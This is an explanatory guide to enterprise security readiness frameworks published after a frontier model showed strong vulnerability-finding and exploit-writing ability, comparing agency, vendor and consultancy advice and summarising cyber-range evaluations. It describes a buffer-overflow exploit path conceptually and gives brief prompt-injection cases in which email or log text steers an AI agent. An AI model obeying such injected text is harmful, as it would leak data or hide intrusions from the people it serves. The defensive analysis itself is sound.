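# Preparing enterprise security teams for frontier AI models: the readiness frameworks and how to use them

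## What frontier AI readiness means and why the frameworks appeared

Frontier AI readiness is an organisation's ability to keep its systems secure now that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Since April 2026, AI companies, security vendors, consultancies, professional bodies and government agencies have published readiness frameworks, sets of steps, questions or controls that a security team can work through. They did so because on 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from general release.

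### How an organisation defends its software

A large enterprise runs a lot of software that it did not write, including operating systems, browsers, databases, and the open-source components inside them. Some of this software has vulnerabilities, which are flaws that weaken its security. An exploit is a working method of using such a flaw, often a short program or a specially built file or network message. When a vendor learns of a vulnerability, it writes a patch, a corrected version of the code that each customer then has to install. Installing it takes time because staff must find the affected machines, check that the new version breaks nothing, get approval, and restart systems that people are using.

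A CVE is a known vulnerability listed under its own number in a public catalogue. A big organisation can have thousands of open CVEs at once, so it needs a way to decide which to fix first. The US cyber agency CISA keeps a catalogue, called KEV, of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A scoring system called EPSS gives a daily estimate of the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) gives the usual advice to patch everything in KEV first, then everything above a chosen EPSS score.

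A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone discovers or uses it. An N-day has a published fix that some users have not yet installed. The patch gap is the period in which those users remain exposed, and the time to exploit is the interval between a vulnerability's disclosure and its first known exploitation. Much of enterprise security consists of keeping the patch gap shorter than the time to exploit.

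The chief information security officer, or CISO, answers to the rest of management for the company's security. Analysts in the security operations centre, or SOC, review alerts from monitoring tools, decide which ones matter, and contain the intrusions they confirm, for example by taking a server offline or replacing a stolen credential. The CISO and the SOC both assume that some attacks will succeed, so they care about blast radius, which is how much an attacker can reach after compromising one system or account.

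### One flaw, from discovery to exploitation

The vulnerability CVE-2026-4747 existed for 17 years in the network file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system. When a computer connects to the file server, the server copies part of the incoming message into a 128-byte memory buffer, starting 32 bytes in, which leaves room for 96 bytes. The code checks the length of the data against the wrong limit and accepts up to 400 bytes. Data of that length overwrites 304 bytes of memory past the end of the buffer, and an attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can control what the server does next.

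In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how the model found the flaw. They put the source code in an isolated environment and gave the model a prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model first ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain something interesting. Separate copies then each took a file, read the code, guessed at a possible vulnerability and ran the program to test the guess. After several hours and hundreds of files, one run produced a complete exploit that let anyone on the internet take full control of the server without logging in. No one helped the model after the initial prompt. An independent research company had already got an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

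An overlong copy is an ordinary bug, and a competent reviewer who looked at that line would probably have seen it. For 17 years no one did, or no one reported it. Expert attention is scarce, and people skip code they assume somebody else has checked. Automated testing also misses bugs. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes, had run one line in the video library FFmpeg five million times without exposing the 16-year-old flaw in it. A model that reads code can work out which unusual input would trigger a fault, and an operator can run the model on every file.

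Building the exploit also showed that the FreeBSD flaw was dangerous, which reading the code alone had not settled. Compilers often place a guard value next to a memory space like this one to detect overruns, and Carlini and colleagues first expected that guard to make the flaw harmless. The guard was missing because the compiler setting in use adds it only to functions that hold text characters, and the programmer had declared this space as integers. Defenders with a long list of suspected flaws therefore have a practical reason to want exploits as well as bug reports, since exploits show which flaws are dangerous.

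The patch for a flaw of this kind can be as small as a corrected length check. Once it is public, server owners can install it to protect themselves, but attackers can also compare the old code with the new, see which check changed, and learn where to send an overlong message. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call the patch a roadmap to the bug. Turning a patch into an exploit used to be slow, specialised work, which gave organisations more time to patch. The WannaCry malware outbreak of 2017 struck 59 days after Microsoft had issued the fix.

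Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 18 published security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages. The first working exploit took just under an hour. If the run had begun when Mozilla added that fix to Firefox's public source code, the exploit would have been ready about 18 days before the corrected browser reached users. The test used the engine without the rest of the browser, and an attacker must still find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But writing the exploit was the step that depended most on rare expertise, and the usual patching timetables were based on that step being slow.

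### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic announced the model together with a programme for using it defensively. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven partners besides the company itself: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The idea was to give defenders a head start before models of similar ability became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, name the model's skill at building exploits as a main reason for the restricted release. (Anthropic has since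 widened access, and in October 2026 it moved the Glasswing members into a tiered programme for verified security professionals.)

The most widely repeated figure came from a test on Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6, until then Anthropic's best model, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. When Carlini and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 to turn them into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded 29 more times. The test program imitated the part of Firefox that handles web pages but left out the sandbox, which keeps a hijacked page away from the rest of the computer, so the 181 exploits represent only the first stage of an attack on a real browser. In a separate case, Mythos Preview chained four vulnerabilities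 into an exploit that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's.

A broader test pointed the same way. Carlini and colleagues ran the models against about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure each could cause on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and went no higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten fully patched targets. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely.

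The model also failed at some things, which is useful for defenders to know. It found remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most servers. After several thousand scans it still had not exploited any of them remotely, because the kernel's layered defences held. Its successful Linux exploits let someone who already had an ordinary account on the machine take full control of it.

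Over 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched on the day of the announcement, so it withheld the details. It considered thousands of them serious, and the human experts it hired to check 198 of the reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. In April, security teams outside the programme could not look up the flaws or test for them, but they could expect a long run of urgent patches.

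Three days after the announcement, Anthropic published seven recommendations for security teams. On 23 April, NCSC New Zealand published *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), which cites Mythos Preview as the reason for asking what such models mean for defenders. CSA Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* found no sign that attackers were yet misusing these capabilities but advised organisations to plan ahead. The British government recommended the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, according to techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*.

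That last position makes it fair to ask whether new frameworks were needed. Anthropic concedes that much of its list was already standard practice. It wrote the list anyway because it expects AI models to uncover vast numbers of old bugs within 24 months, and it tells teams to plan for a tenfold rise in the findings they must handle. An organisation can have all the standard controls in place and still lack the staff or the approval process to run them fast enough to keep up.

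### Defending against the models and securing one's own

"Readiness" covers two jobs, though many documents use the word for only one of them. One is to defend against attackers who use frontier models. The other is to secure the organisation's own use of AI, including chatbots that staff paste documents into, coding assistants, and AI agents, which use tools to take actions over several steps instead of only answering.

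An attacker with a frontier model still needs a way in that defenders would recognise, such as an unpatched server or a stolen password, but an attacker who targets the company's own AI agent may not need a software flaw. He can use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in the agent's input so that the agent follows them. If an agent can read and send email, a message from a stranger could make it forward confidential files.

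Work on the first job tends to create more of the second. Anthropic advises security teams to let a model investigate every alert before a person sees it, with read-only access to the logs. This may well be the only way to keep up with the volume. But logs are full of text that outsiders supply, such as user names typed into a login page, so the model also reads whatever an attacker typed. Read-only access stops the model from changing anything, but an attacker can still try to persuade it that an intrusion is harmless.

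The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew a similar distinction before Mythos Preview became public. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which has three areas called Secure, Defend and Thwart. NIST's slides describe these as securing AI in the enterprise, using AI to protect the enterprise, and protecting the enterprise from AI. Defend is one way to achieve Thwart, which means resisting attackers who use AI. Barbara Cuthill, one of the profile's authors, said in NIST's press release that every organisation would eventually have to deal with all three.

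Several of the April 2026 documents deal almost entirely with attackers. Anthropic's seven recommendations run from patching to incident response and mention AI mostly as a tool for defenders. NCSC New Zealand gives senior leaders eleven questions to ask their security teams, none of them about the AI systems the organisation itself runs. Its advice to developers addresses the subject once, saying they should consider how to use frontier models safely in code review. That scope is reasonable, but a team that uses one of these documents as its whole plan will have nobody responsible for the agents its own colleagues are installing.

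### Safety frameworks and general standards

Readiness frameworks are easy to confuse with the safety frameworks that AI developers write about their own models. Safety frameworks are company policies for managing catastrophic risks, with names such as "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework". Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) counted twelve of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, and the EU's Code of Practice asks its signatories to supply one to regulators. A company that only uses AI has no part in carrying them out.

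Older security standards are broader than the readiness frameworks. The best known in the United States is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0 (CSF 2.0). MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments* quotes NIST's description of it as "guidelines and a common language" for organisations of every size and sector. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) lists its six functions as Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover, with governance central to the rest. CSF 2.0 describes the results a security programme should achieve against any threat, while the readiness frameworks select the measures that frontier models make urgent and often set deadlines for them.

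## Choosing a framework to work from

A team that already reports against CSF 2.0 or a similar standard can keep doing so and use a readiness framework to decide what to do first. By the summer of 2026, well over a dozen readiness frameworks were available, and much of their advice overlaps. They differ in how specific they are, which of the two readiness jobs they cover, and what their authors hope to sell the reader.

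### Two frameworks for a team with a CISO

*The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (2026) explains how to build a "Mythos-ready" security programme. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, produced the briefing with the SANS Institute, a company that trains security staff, and OWASP, a non-profit foundation that writes guidance on software security. They released it on 14 April, one week after Anthropic's announcement.

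It contains 10 questions, 13 risks, 11 actions and a board briefing. A CISO can put the questions to the security team, copy the risks into the company's risk register, assign the actions to named people, and take the last part to the directors who approve the budget. With most of the other frameworks, the CISO has to write the board paper. Anyone can download the briefing without an account. The alliance also advertised a $9,000 package on the download page, available until 30 September, of corporate membership and what it calls Frontier Ready Support.

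Anthropic's seven steps came out four days before the briefing. Donny Greenberg, Jason Clinton, Jackie Bow and others in the company's security engineering and research teams wrote them for people who do similar work. The steps cover patching, handling the coming volume of vulnerability reports, testing code before release, searching existing code, containing intruders, reducing internet exposure, and incident response. Teams that report against ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, or SOC 2, an audit scheme for service companies, can match the steps to controls they already track.

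Anthropic ranked familiar controls by which it had seen hold up and which it had seen weaken. It publishes no data behind the ranking, so readers have to trust its judgement, but in April 2026 few others had watched a model of this kind attack real systems. Anthropic also ends every step with a first task small enough to start at once. For example, to begin searching existing code, a team picks one internet-facing service that few people look after, scans it properly, and uses the cost to estimate what a larger programme would need.

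The two documents work well together. The briefing helps a CISO plan and persuade others, and Anthropic's steps give engineers tasks they can start right away. Neither is much use to an organisation without engineers, but Anthropic wrote a separate short list for that case.

### What governments have published

The heads of six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States signed a joint call to action on 22 June 2026 (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). Two of the agencies, the National Security Agency and CISA, are American. The call to action is addressed to governments and businesses of every size, and mainly to their leaders. The agencies say that a company needs controls and that its leaders must be confident those controls will work during a real incident.

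The six agency heads recommend five actions: reduce the attack surface, patch faster, deal with unsupported systems, tighten access controls, and prepare for incidents. They admit that none of this is new. They set no deadlines and name no tools, so a technical team will learn little from the statement. It is more useful to a CISO asking for money, because all six signed the claim that the timeline "is not years, it is months".

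On 1 May, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned in a blog post of a "patch wave", a rush of urgent software updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. He argued that skilled people with AI tools make it more likely that someone will find and exploit such flaws at scale, as The Record reported in *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. His advice is closer to an order of work than a framework. Teams should patch the devices at the edge of their network first, then work inwards to cloud systems and their own premises, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. For the rest, he refers readers to existing schemes, including two mentioned by Computer Weekly: Cyber Essentials, a certification in basic security, and the Cyber Assessment Framework,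 for operators of essential services.

New Zealand also has an NCSC, which has written guidance for three audiences. Its April guidance gave senior leaders questions to ask. On 4 June, *Cyber readiness in the Frontier AI era* (2026) advised decision-makers in government departments to check their compliance with existing national standards, make an executive accountable for frontier AI risk, and fix the gaps they find. Two weeks later, the agency published *Frontier AI* (2026) for network defenders. One of its six recommended actions covers the organisation's own AI, and advises teams that scan their code with a model to run the model in a sandbox with only the permissions it needs.

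According to the June advice to departments, government entities "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay ...". The wording is Australian, and Australia's Department of Home Affairs had told its own agencies the same, as reported in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*.

Anthropic seems to disagree, since it tells teams to scan their code with the same kind of model an attacker would use, and says that if they do only one thing to test code before release, it should be this. The two positions are close, though, because Anthropic also says that publicly available models weaker than Mythos Preview can already find serious flaws, so scanning does not depend on the restricted model. Most government departments also buy far more software than they write. A department that buys its software protects itself mainly by installing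 the vendor's patches and taking old systems offline, and neither requires a frontier model. An organisation that writes its own code has to search it for flaws itself, because no vendor will do so.

In *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, New Zealand's NCSC reports that it has access to frontier models and is working with the providers so that it can advise others. The June advice is more credible because the agency uses the models itself.

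The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA Singapore) published its advisory for enterprises on 15 April. It is unrelated to the Cloud Security Alliance, which has the same initials, so a search for "the CSA guidance" can easily lead to the wrong document.

All of these government documents are free and open to anyone.

### What security vendors offer

CrowdStrike, which sells software that detects and blocks attacks, was a partner in Project Glasswing. Its *Five Steps for Frontier AI Security Readiness* recommends that teams prioritise risks by how exploitable they are, keep testing their exposure, enforce identity controls continuously, detect and respond at machine speed, and apply AI "deliberately and securely". The landing page lists these steps too briefly to work from, and the explanation is in a white paper that readers have to download separately. Every step describes a kind of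 product that CrowdStrike sells or uses.

Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, has spread its advice over several documents on different topics. Unit 42, its threat research and consulting arm, published short answers to the ten questions it hears most from CISOs. The tenth is how Palo Alto Networks is helping its customers. For a list of tasks, Unit 42 refers readers to the Frontier AI CISO Checklist, a set of hardening steps by the company's CISO, Marc Benoit.

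Unit 42 also sells a consulting service, which Palo Alto Networks launched on 17 April (*Introducing Unit 42 Frontier AI Defense*, 2026). Consultants first use frontier models to find the weaknesses an attacker would be most likely to chain together. They then compare the customer's defences with what they think AI-driven attacks require, write a roadmap, and help carry it out. Customers also get six months of free access to three of the company's products. Public bodies and companies that already use any of the three are not eligible, which suggests that the offer is mainly meant to win new customers. A company that builds its monitoring on the free licences will have to decide after six months whether to pay for them or rebuild.

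The same company, Palo Alto Networks, has written one of the fullest guides to securing an organisation's own AI, a three-phase roadmap in its free online reference library. During the first 30 days, the team finds out where the organisation uses AI and freezes any agent that nobody can account for. By day 90 it should have working controls, and by month 12 a permanent operation with its own budget. A companion page, the Frontier AI Security Checklist, has headings such as inventory, data, identity and evaluation. Its name is almost the same as that of Benoit's list, so a manager who assigns the "Palo Alto checklist" should say which one.

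*How CISOs Can Prepare for Frontier AI Cyber Threats* is entirely public and has the only maturity model among the main frameworks. It comes from Bitsight, which rates companies' security by examining the systems they expose to the internet. An organisation places itself at one of five stages: Reactive, Informed, Prioritized, Integrated or Resilient. A Reactive organisation scans occasionally, ranks flaws by severity alone and patches every quarter. A Resilient one assumes that some attacks will succeed and concentrates on keeping the business running. The framework also includes a 15-item checklist to help a team see what it lacks.

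A maturity model is useful for explaining to directors why a programme needs several years of funding, but less useful for deciding what an engineer should do next. Bitsight also writes its own product into its model, in which an organisation at the third stage uses signals "such as Bitsight's DVE score" to decide what to patch. A team can reach that stage with the free EPSS score and the KEV catalogue, which serve much the same purpose.

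### What the consultancies add

Most consultancies agree that organisations are too slow. PwC Netherlands' *Claude Mythos and the acceleration of cyber risks* (2026) says the main difficulty is speed of execution, not detecting problems. Deloitte's *Machine speed, human decisions* makes the same point about vulnerability management, whose routines assume that people find flaws at a human pace. NTT DATA's *Beyond Claude Mythos Preview* says the bottleneck has moved from finding vulnerabilities to resolving them. This diagnosis suits firms that sell reorganisation, but Anthropic agrees with it, warning that manual approval steps are now the main source of risk in patching. Anthropic sells models, so it would gain more from saying that the problem was finding flaws.

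The consulting firms' documents are mostly essays for executives. PwC's *When every weakness is visible* (2026) tells business leaders to treat AI-driven vulnerability discovery as an enterprise risk and to narrow the gap with scanning, careful configuration and rehearsed response plans. PwC's *Preparing for the vulnerability onslaught* (2026) adds that companies should extend their existing security programme instead of replacing it, and offers new services that run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Bain calls for structural change and tells companies to assume that adversaries are developing capabilities equal to those of Mythos. Accenture recommends reducing technical debt (the backlog of old systems and postponed fixes) and hardening identity and network boundaries. The same article promotes Accenture's Cyber.AI product and invites CISOs to book a briefing.

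NTT DATA's blog post *Frontier AI is here* is one of the more measured accounts. It says that fully autonomous advanced attacks have not become common and that the immediate danger is established techniques getting faster and cheaper. The full paper is a separate download.

Two firms have gone further and published guidance a team could follow. Sia Partners' *The 30 Day Mythos Readiness Sprint* (2026) is a 30-day playbook for companies outside Project Glasswing, covering nine areas of work. It also asks the board to authorise AI-enabled defence and give the CISO more authority. Goel's *Frontier AI and the new CISO mandate*, from the Indian IT services company HCLTech, proposes five priorities that deal mostly with the organisation's own AI. The most useful is to decide in advance which actions an AI system may take alone, which need a person's approval, and which it should never take.

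On the points that matter most for choosing, the main documents compare as follows.

| Document | Structure | Time scale | Readiness job | What the author sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, SANS and OWASP briefing | 10 questions, 13 risks, 11 actions, board briefing | A standing programme | Mainly attackers | Membership and support (the alliance), training (SANS) |
| Anthropic, seven steps | 7 steps with first tasks, plus a short list for small organisations | Prepares for the next 24 months | Mainly attackers | AI models |
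| CrowdStrike, five steps | 5 steps | None given | Mainly attackers | Detection, identity and exposure products |
| Palo Alto Networks, Unit 42 service | 3 components under contract | 6 months of free product access | Mainly attackers | The service and the products |
| Palo Alto Networks, roadmap | 3 phases | 30 days, 90 days, 12 months | Own AI | AI security products and services |
| Bitsight, maturity model | 5 stages, 15-item checklist | None for the stages | Attackers | Security ratings, DVE score, supplier monitoring |
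| Sia Partners, sprint | 9 areas of work | 30 days | Mainly attackers | Consulting |
| Goel, HCLTech | 5 priorities | None given | Mainly own AI | IT and security services |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, call to action | 4 requests to leaders, 5 practical actions | "Months", no deadlines | Attackers | Nothing |
| UK NCSC, patch wave post | Order of patching, pointers to existing schemes | Prepare now | Attackers | Nothing |
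| New Zealand's NCSC, June guidance for defenders | 6 actions | None given | Attackers, plus safe use of AI for scanning | Nothing |

### Where the advice comes from

Many of the documents a CISO might consult derive from one another, so the same advice in ten of them does not amount to ten independent confirmations. New Zealand's 4 June guidance is adapted, with acknowledgement, from an advisory by two Australian bodies. The Australian Government version warns of a "vulnerability storm", a phrase probably taken from the Cloud Security Alliance's title, and the New Zealand text repeats it. Bitsight also uses the phrase and credits the alliance.

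Companies have also built products and services around lists published by others. Zscaler, a cloud security vendor, mapped the alliance briefing's 11 actions to its own products. Security Risk Advisors, a consultancy, sells a programme built on the same actions. Within weeks, companies did the same with the UK agency's post. Check Point's *The NCSC patch wave is coming* explains how the company's exposure management product helps public bodies prepare, and Black Kite's *NCSC Says the Patch Wave Is Coming* (2026) applies the warning to suppliers, whose risk Black Kite monitors.

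A mapping like Zscaler's can save customers time by showing which features of a product they already own would serve each action. It is a poor guide to the actions themselves, because the vendor has a strong incentive to match a product to every action, including those that mainly need a decision or more staff.

The consultancies and vendors also have partnerships with each other. Palo Alto Networks' *A New Era of Security* (2026), published on 7 May, names Accenture, Armadin, Deloitte, IBM, NTT DATA and PwC as partners in the company's Frontier AI Alliance. Two weeks later, PwC's *Find it first* (2026) promoted the Unit 42 service as a joint offer. A company that asks one of these consultancies for a neutral opinion on which vendor's framework to adopt should ask about the partnership first.

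Figures change as they pass from one document to the next. Sia Partners writes that more than 99% of vulnerabilities are still undisclosed, but Anthropic's 99% was the share of flaws it had found itself that were not yet patched. Sia Partners also gives a cost of under $20,000 "per attack chain". The closest match in Anthropic's April reports is the OpenBSD figure from Carlini and colleagues, which covered a thousand scanning runs rather than one attack. Anyone putting a number in a board paper should trace it back to the laboratory or agency that measured it.

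### Weighing the commercial interest

Vendors may know things that agencies and standards bodies don't. Palo Alto Networks says it had early access to the newest models for several months. Unit 42 investigates real break-ins, and reports that identity problems, such as stolen passwords and over-privileged accounts, played a part in 89% of its cases. Anthropic could watch its own model defeat some defences and fail against others. This evidence is worth using even though the vendors also have something to sell.

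Their published claims are harder to check. Palo Alto Networks says that frontier models did a year's worth of manual penetration testing in about three weeks, but it doesn't explain in either post about the result how it compared the two. The result may well be right, since it fits what Anthropic reported in April, but customers can't infer from it how much a similar exercise would find in their own systems.

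A team can separate advice from sales pitch by checking whether a source with nothing to sell recommends the same thing. The 89% figure supports buying identity products, which Palo Alto Networks sells. But the Five Eyes agencies, which sell nothing, also include stronger identity and access controls among their five actions, so the need is real even if a team doesn't have to buy the product. Teams should be more cautious about a recommendation that appears only in documents from companies selling the remedy. If a vendor claims that only an AI-driven platform can keep up with attackers, the team should test the platform on its own alerts before signing a contract.

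The Five Eyes agencies tell leaders to deal with unsupported legacy systems, which they call strategic liabilities. CrowdStrike's five steps and Bitsight's 15 checklist items don't mention retiring old systems, perhaps because vendors earn no licence fees when customers do so. Accenture does mention technical debt, which consultancies earn a good deal from clearing.

Bitsight says that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan found 14 of Bitsight's measurements correlated with real security incidents, and that the analyst firm Forrester ranked the company as a leader among risk ratings platforms. The correlation is a reason to take the ratings seriously, but it does not show that a company that moves from the second stage of the maturity model to the fourth will suffer fewer breaches.

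Agencies are independent, but their advice is general because they write for every kind of organization. Anthropic, for example, sets a deadline in hours for patching some systems, whereas the Five Eyes agencies say only that delays increase risk. It makes sense for many teams to take their list of priorities from an agency and the details from a vendor.

### Choosing by size and sector

An organisation without a security team should start with the list Anthropic wrote for it, which has four actions:

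- Turn on automatic updates for the operating system, the browser and every application that offers them. Anthropic calls this the single most effective step, and it takes no continuing effort.
- Pay a provider to run databases, logins and email instead of hosting them, so that someone with a security team does the patching.
- Use passkeys or hardware security keys on every account that accepts them, because text-message codes can be intercepted and people reuse passwords.
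- Switch on the free security tools of the service that hosts the organisation's code. GitHub, for example, gives public projects free scanning for flaws and leaked passwords.

Open-source maintainers should also publish a file that says whom to contact about a vulnerability, since AI scanning will bring them more reports.

The list is short enough that a busy owner might finish it, but it doesn't cover recovery after an attack. New Zealand's ten minimum standards include data recovery and response planning, and a small firm should add at least a tested backup and a page saying whom to call. A British firm can also seek Cyber Essentials certification and sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service. The government recommends both in the open letter that techUK summarises. A firm that pays a contractor to run its computers can ask the contractor NCSC New Zealand's April questions, starting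 with how the contractor would cope if patches came more often.

A medium-sized company with a few security staff can use the five Five Eyes actions as its headings and take tasks and deadlines from Anthropic's steps. It probably does not need the Cloud Security Alliance's 13 risks or a maturity model. A large enterprise needs to coordinate many teams and report to a board, so the briefing is the better starting point, with Anthropic's steps for the engineers. If staff are already installing AI agents, the company should add the Palo Alto Networks roadmap, because the briefing and the seven steps deal mainly with attackers. Unit 42's paid service, or one like it, makes most sense for an organisation that has money but lacks people who can run frontier models against its own systems.

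Some organisations can choose a framework by sector before considering their size. Government departments in Australia and New Zealand should begin with their own national advisories, which tie the work to rules they already have to follow. Operators of essential services in Britain can use the Cyber Assessment Framework. On 8 May, Australia's financial regulator wrote to licensed financial firms and market participants about frontier AI and cyber resilience, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Securities and Investments Commission issued letter on assessment of frontier AI models*. A firm that received the letter should work through it first and then map other frameworks onto it, since the regulator is likely to judge the firm's answers against that letter.

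Companies that write their own software need more than the agencies' basics. PwC Australia's *Annual Threat Dynamics 2026* advises them to rank their in-house code by priority, run it through whatever model is available now, then repeat when a stronger one arrives, and to set money aside for the fixes. Factories and utilities often cannot patch quickly. The Five Eyes agencies warn about operational systems with long update cycles, and New Zealand's guidance for defenders advises keeping such systems off the internet wherever possible.

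The easiest mistake is to adopt too many frameworks. Bitsight, itself a vendor, describes security teams in "a state of perpetual pivoting" because every new threat brings a new set of must-have products. A team that follows three frameworks at once will inventory the same servers three times under different names and may never patch them. It is better to choose one main framework for dealing with attackers and one for the organisation's own AI, with a named person responsible for each. If another document contains a useful action that both lack, the team can add it to the existing list.

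## Assessing the threat

No framework covers who might attack a particular organisation or what an intruder would find there, so each team has to work this out itself. The evidence is easy to misread because capability in tests, use in real attacks and damage done are separate, and one can rise a long way before the others. In April 2026, for example, Mythos Preview wrote dozens of Firefox exploits in Anthropic's tests, while CSA Singapore found no sign that attackers were misusing such models. A board paper that presents a test result as an attack already under way will lose credibility when a director asks for an example.

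### What the models can do in tests

The tests closest to an enterprise's situation come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates new models. It built two ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted along an attack route. One, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines on four sub-networks. Its route has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network and works alone.

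Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every step of AISI's test. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version kept the same name, so a security team that only watches for launches can miss a significant improvement.

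The other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial site. The first version of Mythos Preview failed because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so that result was little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. The later version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A factory or utility should not rely on unusual control systems to keep an attacker out, particularly if staff can reach those systems from the office network.

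The ranges have no defenders or detection tools, and a model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access. It cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. A security team can apply this finding by comparing its own network with the ranges. If any office computer can connect to any server and nobody reads the alerts between Friday evening and Monday morning, the network closely resembles the ranges every weekend.

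AISI also measures how quickly models are getting better at hacking. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a large set of short hacking tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or almost a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above that trend. AISI does not know whether they mark the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

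### Which attackers have which models

Anthropic and OpenAI can refuse requests, monitor accounts and close them. Nobody can do this with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and run them on private machines. Defenders can therefore use the lag between the best closed and open models to estimate when ordinary criminals will have unmonitored access to a given capability.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A long attempt on a cyber range, using 100 million tokens (fragments of text that a model processes), cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, about $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far. At these prices, an attacker can afford to fail many times and to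 try many companies.

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

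By the summer of 2026, a criminal with a free model could sometimes take over a badly defended network, but could not expect it to build a top-grade browser exploit. That has probably changed since. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, one as good as April's Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November. AISI warns that the earlier lag does not predict whether open models will match so large a jump, but a cautious team will plan as if they already have.

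### The dispute over hype

Many people doubted Anthropic's account in April. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, quoted a sceptic who thought it "smells overhyped", since outsiders could not test the model and it was unclear how much human experts had contributed. Marcus added that a system can do harm without human-level general intelligence.

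AISI's tests partly answered the complaint, because AISI is an outsider and ran the model itself. The fullest answer came in June from the research group Epoch AI, which treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Some commentators had called the two models equal. Epoch AI found this mistake understandable, because they were often looking at results from an early version of Mythos Preview, and both models scored close to the maximum on several of the older tests.

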